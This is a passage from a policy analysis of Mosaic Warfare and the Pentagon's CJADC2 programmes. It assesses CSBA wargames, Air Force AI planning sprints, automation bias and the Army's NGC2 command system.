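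Small units also have less fuel and endurance, and often no crew to repair them. Larger ships and aircraft may have to carry them to the fight, and Clark and colleagues said that supplying them needed more research. They wanted to keep most of the existing force. For the wargames, they assumed that about $100 billion of a projected $2.3 trillion in procurement money up to 2035 would go to the new units.

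Walton's slides present Mosaic Warfare as the second and third waves of an evolution that JADC2 started. On this view, the two programmes seem less opposed than Clark's articles suggest, because units that specialise in one function need links to the units that perform the others.

### An illustration with the complexity score

Clark and colleagues measured the complexity of a force package by counting the kill chains it could form, each a combination of sensor, command node and weapon, and taking the natural logarithm of the total. An increase of 2.3 in the score means roughly ten times as many kill chains. The following table illustrates the arithmetic with forces invented for this report.

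| Force | Possible kill chains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three self-contained ships, each working alone | 3 | 1.1 |
| The same three ships, fully linked | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 3.3 |
| Six sensors, three command nodes and six weapons, fully linked | 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 | 4.7 |
| The same small units, split into three cells of two sensors, one node and two weapons | 3 × (2 × 1 × 2) = 12 | 2.5 |
| The same small units with every link cut | 0 | undefined |

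After the jamming, the small units still have four times as many kill chains as the three isolated ships, so the force keeps some options. But it loses 96 of its 108 chains, because those depended on connections between the cells. The loss looks mild in the score because the score is logarithmic. It falls by a little less than half, while the number of chains falls by 89 per cent.

The second row is awkward for Clark because linking the three ships multiplies their kill chains by nine, while replacing them with specialised units multiplies that total by only four. Other numbers would give other proportions, but connection is clearly a large part of the benefit he expects from Mosaic Warfare. He could answer that much of this benefit can come from short links, which are harder to jam. The last row shows how much he depends on those links surviving. A sensor with no link to a weapon cannot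 strike anything, whereas a self-contained ship can fight without working radios, which the study lists as its advantage.

Each isolated cell also has only four kill chains, which a junior officer could compare without a computer. Timing, routes and enemy reactions add many more possibilities, but the software's ability to search huge numbers of combinations is most useful when communications are good.

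The score counts all combinations, including useless ones. It would give a sonar paired with an anti-aircraft missile the same credit as a radar paired with that missile. Two identical rockets count as two options even if the same defence would stop both. The score therefore cannot measure optionality, which concerns workable courses of action. A high score also does not show that an enemy would be confused, and the study's wargames had no live opponent to test this on.

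Reichborn-Kjennerud (2022), in *Mosaic Warfare og fremtidig amerikansk krigføring*, a report for Norway's Defence Commission, criticised a wider American habit of treating war as a mathematical problem and neglecting what is hard to calculate, such as morale and will. This criticism fits the score well but is less fair to the study as a whole, which focuses on the enemy commander's understanding of the situation and uses the count as a rough stand-in for it.

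### Converging plans

Clark and Patt expected junior leaders' varied choices to make the force unpredictable, but shared software could undo this. If every cell uses the same planning tool, commanders in similar situations will get similar advice, and an enemy who has seen one cell fight will have learned something about the others. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call this "algorithmic monoculture" in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, and argue that shared AI systems reduce the variety of thinking that an armed force needs to recognise novelty and deception.

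Clark and Patt made the problem more likely by suggesting that the tools start from "playbooks" of earlier real or simulated operations, which AI would adapt to the current mission. They had a practical reason, because building every plan from scratch would probably take too long. But starting from playbooks is hard to reconcile with Clark's demand for plans outside past experience.

He has no direct answer to this objection, but his design partly addresses it. Cells would have different units, and their commanders would set different tasks, limits on risk and estimates of the enemy, so the same software would often recommend different plans. The study also says the software might propose unorthodox plans that look less likely to succeed but work better because the enemy does not expect them.

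That helps only while the enemy cannot reproduce the software's reasoning. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can extract the logic of the publicly released AI models underlying the Pentagon's systems without breaking into those systems. An enemy with a similar planner could run it on the same situation and see which plans it ranked highest, including those meant to be surprising.

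One remedy would be for the software to choose at random among plans of similar merit. But isolated cells are supposed to avoid getting in each other's way by predicting what friendly commanders will do, and more randomness makes those predictions worse. Friendly units have to be able to predict each other's plans without the enemy being able to do the same, so the enemy would benefit from stealing the planning model. Clark and colleagues did not say how to protect it.

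### A flaw in every cell

Cells with their own sensors would protect the force against the danger Clark fears, a single false track on an admiral's screen. But if every cell runs the same software and that software mistakes a certain kind of decoy for a launcher, an enemy who discovers the error can use it against all of them. A faulty update could do similar damage even if no enemy were involved.

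*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, draws on the safeguards that nuclear states developed for their weapons. One of these is containment, which means limiting how much of the force any one part of the command system can reach and avoiding a vulnerability common to all the parts. Clark's cells limit that reach, at least while they are separate, but shared software could easily give them a common vulnerability.

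Torges is mainly concerned with forces in which machines have replaced most of the people who could question an order. Clark keeps a human commander in each cell, and the study proposes that the software explain its recommendations and that commanders scrutinise them at first. A captain who knows the local waters might notice that a supposed launcher is somewhere no truck could go. These checks offer protection, but they would weaken as commanders came to accept recommendations more readily, which the study expects to happen as the tools improve.

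Clark does not explain how to deal with a flaw in a planner that people cannot see. Different cells could use planners from different suppliers, which would also make the cells' choices more varied. The military would then have to test several systems, and each cell would find it harder to predict what the others would do.

### Ambiguity and escalation

Clark and colleagues argued that a force that is hard to understand should deter an attack, because an aggressor could not be confident of having countered it. Later in the same study, they acknowledged that an enemy's leaders might instead take an ambiguous deployment for weakness, or for preparations to attack, and strike first. Allies, who are used to seeing aircraft carriers and large formations, might also read their absence as a lack of resolve and act on their own. Reichborn-Kjennerud, writing for one of those allies, also listed deterrence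 and the danger of escalation among the problems with Mosaic Warfare.

The study recommends mixing small units with traditional ones in the forces that face adversaries every day, so that the large ships and formations provide the predictability that deterrence and reassurance sometimes need. Clark's 2021 paper adds that small force packages allow a proportionate response to aggression short of war, where a large formation might be excessive. For example, sending a few drones and a patrol boat to a disputed reef is less alarming than sending a carrier.

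According to the study, forward forces facing great powers may often contain a larger share of small, recombinable units than those facing regional powers, to present a more complex picture. China and Russia would then face the most ambiguity, and a misreading by either could be the most dangerous. Confusion would also be hard to end in a crisis, because an enemy commander who cannot tell what American forces intend may also miss the signs that they are trying to stop. Clark and colleagues gave no rule for deciding how much ambiguity is too much, saying only that the mix could vary by region, by opponent and over time.

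## What wargames, AI planning trials and fielded systems show

### The three wargames

In 2020 Clark and colleagues described the benefits of Mosaic Warfare as "largely theoretical" and ran three wargames at CSBA to test them. They set the games in about 2035 and made each enemy stronger than the last. In the first, American forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and defended its government against forces backed by a great power. In the second, a regional power attacked America's allies, and the players had to rescue hostages, protect oil and gas facilities and find nuclear material. The third and hardest was part of a war across the Indian Ocean. The players had to weaken a complex of long-range radars, missiles, air defences and combat aircraft in Tanzania and Kenya.

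Two American teams of roughly equal total strength played each game. The traditional team had the force the Pentagon already intended to buy, and planned by hand. The Mosaic team had many small units alongside some traditional ones, and split into a command group and three planning cells. Each cell typed its task orders into a mock-up of the planning software, which offered three courses of action per turn. Each turn represented two to six hours of fighting. A control group used a computer model to work out the results against a scripted enemy.

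Both teams opened the third game with attacks across the western Indian Ocean, hoping to overwhelm the enemy's commanders. The traditional team had fewer, more expensive units and soon lost so many that it had to attack one target at a time. The Mosaic team accepted worse odds in its early attacks and lost mostly small or uncrewed units. It then concentrated on the main missile sites before spreading out again to stop the enemy from rebuilding. It reached its objectives after two of the three phases, while the traditional team was still hunting launchers in the third. The Mosaic team lost more units, but its losses cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's.

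The study had five hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders can come to trust the software's plans | Players accepted most of them | Players could not write their own |
| Mosaic forces are more complex and make enemy decisions worse | Complexity scores were much higher | No live enemy made any decisions |
| Mosaic commanders can act in more places at once | They did, but the gap narrowed in the third game | The Mosaic side had more players |
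| Mosaic commanders decide faster | Planning times were shorter and more consistent | Only the Mosaic side had the software |
| Mosaic commanders carry out their strategy better | Only they succeeded in the third game | The enemy followed a script |

### What the games tested and what they assumed

The two teams differed in both their forces and their planning tools, so the games cannot separate the two effects. Separating them would have required two more teams, one with traditional forces and the software and one with Mosaic forces and no software. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that a simulation tool might have let the traditional team plan faster, though the team would still have had to assemble its force packages by hand. This weakens the games as evidence against JADC2, because Clark's criticism of JADC2 is about command, and some unknown part of the Mosaic team's success came from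 buying different ships and drones.

One unplanned result supports mission command even without new software. By the third game, returning players on the traditional team had begun to assume that subordinates would handle tactics, which let the team take on more actions at once. But nobody played those subordinates. When losses mounted, the team went back to planning tactics in detail, and its fifth turn took so long that it had no time for a sixth.

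The higher complexity scores were almost guaranteed, since the Mosaic team had more units to combine. It remains unknown whether the complexity confused anyone. The control group sometimes changed the script in response to Mosaic moves, but Clark and colleagues said that complexity was not necessarily the reason, and called for future games with a live enemy. The computer model was also deterministic, so the same moves always produced the same result. This let the researchers replay a turn with different choices, but it left out luck, which matters a lot in a strategy of many risky attacks.

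The extra players on the Mosaic side could have helped or hurt it, because more people can plan more tasks but also take longer to agree.

Clark and colleagues assumed that future engineers would have solved the problems of supply, communications, control software and the autonomy of uncrewed units. The supply assumption was easier to defend in these games than it would be in the western Pacific, because each scenario lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles.

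The assumption about communications matters most for the dispute over JADC2. The games included jamming, but they assumed that every Mosaic unit could exchange data with the others through translation software or relays, and that a commander always had intermittent contact with at least one unit. The players began with much of the connectivity that JADC2 was trying to build. Their success suggests that planning software is valuable once such links exist, but gives no reason to spend less on them.

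### The Air Force's planning sprints

Since 2025, the Air Force has tested planning tools at the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis in Las Vegas, in two-week trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The team responsible for ABMS, the Air Force's contribution to CJADC2, runs the trials. Companies and a team of military programmers write software for one part of the planning process, and the Air Force compares the software with people doing the same work.

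In the second sprint, in July and August 2025, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for each target. In *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, from the U.S. Department of War (formerly Defense), officials reported that the software answered in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said the tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff wrote three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the machines' plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Claude attributed them to the two-week limit on development.

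These accounts are compatible if the human planners also made many mistakes. But the number of plans is also a problem. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. One algorithm's recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time, and at that rate about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. Clark had warned that better connections would give staffs more possible plans than they could review. Software that generates plans without ranking them reliably would make this worse.

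The third sprint, in September 2025, came closer to Clark's proposal because the tools had to build whole courses of action. According to the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, seven development teams worked with American, British and Canadian operators on problems that included long-range strikes, electronic warfare and moving aircraft to new bases. The tools took under a minute to produce plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces, while people typically needed about 19 minutes. Only 48 per cent of the people's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent of the best tool's.

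The result compares the best machine with typical human performance, and Henley gives no score for the average tool or the best human team. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the ABMS team, added caveats. Most of the operators knew air operations, and his team deliberately gave them problems outside their training. They had about 20 pages of documents to absorb beforehand, an hour to solve the problems, and unclassified stand-ins for the systems they normally use. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

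This was a fairly good test of Clark's argument, because his junior commanders would also have to use unfamiliar forces at short notice. A destroyer captain who suddenly acquires an Army rocket battery is in much the same position as that airman. As a general comparison of people with machines, it was unfair to the people. The results support Clark's view that such commanders plan badly on their own and that software could help them.

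Other parts of the trial were much easier than his scenario. The company with the best tool had put all the data into a consistent form for its software, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. A captain under attack could not count on having engineers to do this. The simulation also handled weather poorly, so staff had to announce effects such as closed airfields themselves. Weather had caused the kind of error Claude described, so the 97 per cent score is weak evidence that the developers had fixed it. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

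"Tactically valid" is also a judgement about a plan on paper. The Air Force did not try the plans against an enemy who could respond, so the sprint shares the main weakness of the CSBA games. It also could not test Clark's claim that an unorthodox plan may succeed because the enemy does not expect it.

### Combining the tools

The Air Force held a larger trial in May 2026, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the organisers split planning into three functions: identifying what could be done about a target, ranking the units that could do it, and adding the support they would need. An "orchestrator" built by the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between different companies' tools. Captain Adam Sochia said one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and with the software they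 could complete five or six in that time. This is one officer's impression, and a week's practice probably accounts for part of the gain.

Dividing the work this way could reduce the risk of one flaw spreading to every commander, since the military could replace one company's tool without replacing the rest. But the Air Force still kept its hierarchy. Ohlund said that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, and that the job is to "package the options for the general". Clark would instead give authority to whichever commander can still reach the units.

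Another sprint, in July 2026, put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying the work focused on game theory, the mathematics of making decisions when the outcome also depends on an opponent's decisions. This is a step towards testing against a live enemy, which the earlier tests lacked, but the Air Force published no speed or accuracy figures for the sprint.

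The sprints have made one of Clark's complaints out of date. In September 2024, he and his co-authors wrote that the services' programmes left out the development of courses of action. Within a year, the ABMS team was testing software to develop them.

### Trust and deference

The CSBA players came to trust the software quickly, perhaps too quickly. Clark and colleagues reported that players tended to accept its force packages "without significant question or analysis", and attributed this to the simplicity of the mock-up. Elsewhere in the study, they said that players often questioned plans with novel forces or tactics. Both could be true if players accepted the plans that looked familiar without questioning them. That would be a problem for Clark, because he hopes to surprise an enemy with the unfamiliar plans.

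The players wanted explanations of which units would need to communicate, how the whole operation would unfold, and what each unit contributed. Without knowing each unit's contribution, they were inclined to break up a package and use its units elsewhere. The mock-up could not provide such detail, but it gave each plan a single score that combined its strength against the enemy with how well it matched the commander's instructions. Clark and colleagues warned that the score was not a true measure of capability, but the players relied on it when choosing among the three plans.

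Operators at Nellis also came to like the tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told Henley that some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. The CSBA players had similarly spoken of "85 percent solutions". An incomplete plan is useful to someone who can recognise what is missing. Claude wanted people to keep checking the machines for the foreseeable future, but in the next sprint the operators' own plans were valid less than half the time. They may still have been good at judging plans, which is usually easier than making them. The Air Force could find out by planting subtle errors in the software's plans and counting how many the operators catch.

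The junior commanders Clark most wants to help would have the least experience and no staff to give a second opinion. Measures of trust are weak evidence of whether they would notice a mistake.

### Narrow and general-purpose AI

The prediction models in the 2020 study are narrow AI, each built for one job. Armed forces are now also trying large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can attempt many tasks. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that the US Army has experimented with generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years, but that the technology's true effect on human thinking and decisions is unexplored. Warrior Maven's *Army Integrates Advanced Agentic AI Into Command and Control Technology* reported in 2026 that generative AI was already embedded in the work of an Army command in the Pacific.

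Clark's design required a CSBA player to turn an intention into a task order the software could process. Language models solve this problem because they can read a commander's aims in ordinary prose. But they can write a convincing plan without working out whether the aircraft have enough fuel. They can also hallucinate, presenting invented information as fact. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in the third sprint, though he told Henley that models without training in military jargon remained a risk.

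A sensible system would probably use a language model to interpret the commander's aims and draft plans, and narrower models to test those plans. The orchestrator in the MASH trial would suit that arrangement. The system would still fall short of what the 2020 study called "general AI", provided that people set the aims and approved the plans. But it would have to run on whatever computers an isolated unit carries, which is harder with a large language model than with a small predictive one.

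### CJADC2 after the 2024 milestone

Kathleen Hicks announced in February 2024 that a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 was "real and ready now". According to Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*, she called it "low latency and extremely reliable" but would not disclose where it was or what it was for. Latency is the delay in passing data, so she was describing how well the network performed. Outsiders could not tell from her announcement whether commanders were making better decisions.

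The capability came out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which the Pentagon's digital and AI office was holding every 90 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the experiments in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). The report gives an example from Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East. Planners there used to collect logistics information separately and combine it with their operational plans in documents and slides. After the digital office linked two large data systems, they could see supply problems at once and adjust a course of action to avoid them. Clark and his co-authors had complained that the services neglected logistics and planning. The Pentagon improved both by connecting two systems, which suggests that the choice between connection and decision support is less sharp than Clark's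 articles make it.

The official aims had also moved closer to Clark's views. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely saw the idea of connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter" as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 the team in charge of CJADC2 finished a document listing 12 functions its systems should perform. Half concern planning and directing forces, including generating and choosing courses of action and sending mission-type orders to subordinate commanders. Digital office officials also told GAO that the Pentagon would have no single data repository or integration layer, much as Clark and Patt had advised.

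GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework for judging whether its investments served these goals. Officials at several regional and specialised commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2, and some, including those at Indo-Pacific Command, asked for guidance on what to prioritise. GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework, share lessons from experiments, and tackle obstacles such as excessive secrecy. It lists all three recommendations as open. Clark wanted regional commands to lead by naming their own problems. GAO's interviews suggest that they pursue their own projects, but largely in isolation from one another.

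Local projects also need someone to adopt them. The Washington Times (2026) reported that GAO had found that a system for coordinating attacks across the services languished after the Pentagon's research office prototyped it with Indo-Pacific Command. The Air Force was to take it over as a programme. The system was probably the Joint Fires Network, a planning and targeting tool. Its troubles resemble those of the "orphaned" shared software that Clark and Patt had warned about.

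### The Army's new command system

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's attempt to replace its battlefield network and the software that runs on it. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) breaks down the $3.3 billion that the Army requested for fiscal year 2026:

| Layer | Purpose | Request ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Radios and satellite links | 1,742 |
| Infrastructure | Computing and storage | 1,211 |
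| Applications | Tools for commanders | 215 |
| Data | A common source of data for the tools | 140 |

The first two layers take 89 per cent of the money. This does not prove that the Army cares more about links than decisions, because equipping a division with radios costs far more than giving it another copy of a program. The stated purpose, which is better evidence of the Army's priorities, is to get information to users faster so that they make better decisions. This is close to the reasoning behind network-centric warfare. One of the main applications is a common operating picture, a shared display of enemy positions, terrain and other battlefield information. NGC2 does include decision support, and Army testers reported progress with AI applications in early 2026, but the documents describe better decisions mainly as a result of better data.

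Fielding has begun. Lawrence (2026) reported in October, in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, that the defence company Anduril would first extend the common data layer to I Corps, whose four divisions may operate thousands of miles apart in the Pacific. The Army had chosen Anduril over Lockheed Martin in June to lead work on that layer, after the two developed rival systems for nearly a year. In a large test in the Mojave Desert in July, soldiers cooled overheating equipment with T-shirts soaked in ice water, and their new drones were not connected to NGC2. Senior officers still called the test a success. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the total cost.

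Clark's first premise was that jamming would break long-distance links, and the Army has only partly tested NGC2 under those conditions. In a trial in January and February 2026, its evaluators found the communications resilient but had not stressed them to full capacity. They planned later tests of how the data layer and the cloud work together when communications are poor or absent, which should show whether the software keeps running in an isolated unit. Testing context-centric command would require a different exercise, in which a headquarters goes silent and a junior officer takes over nearby units that belong to another commander.
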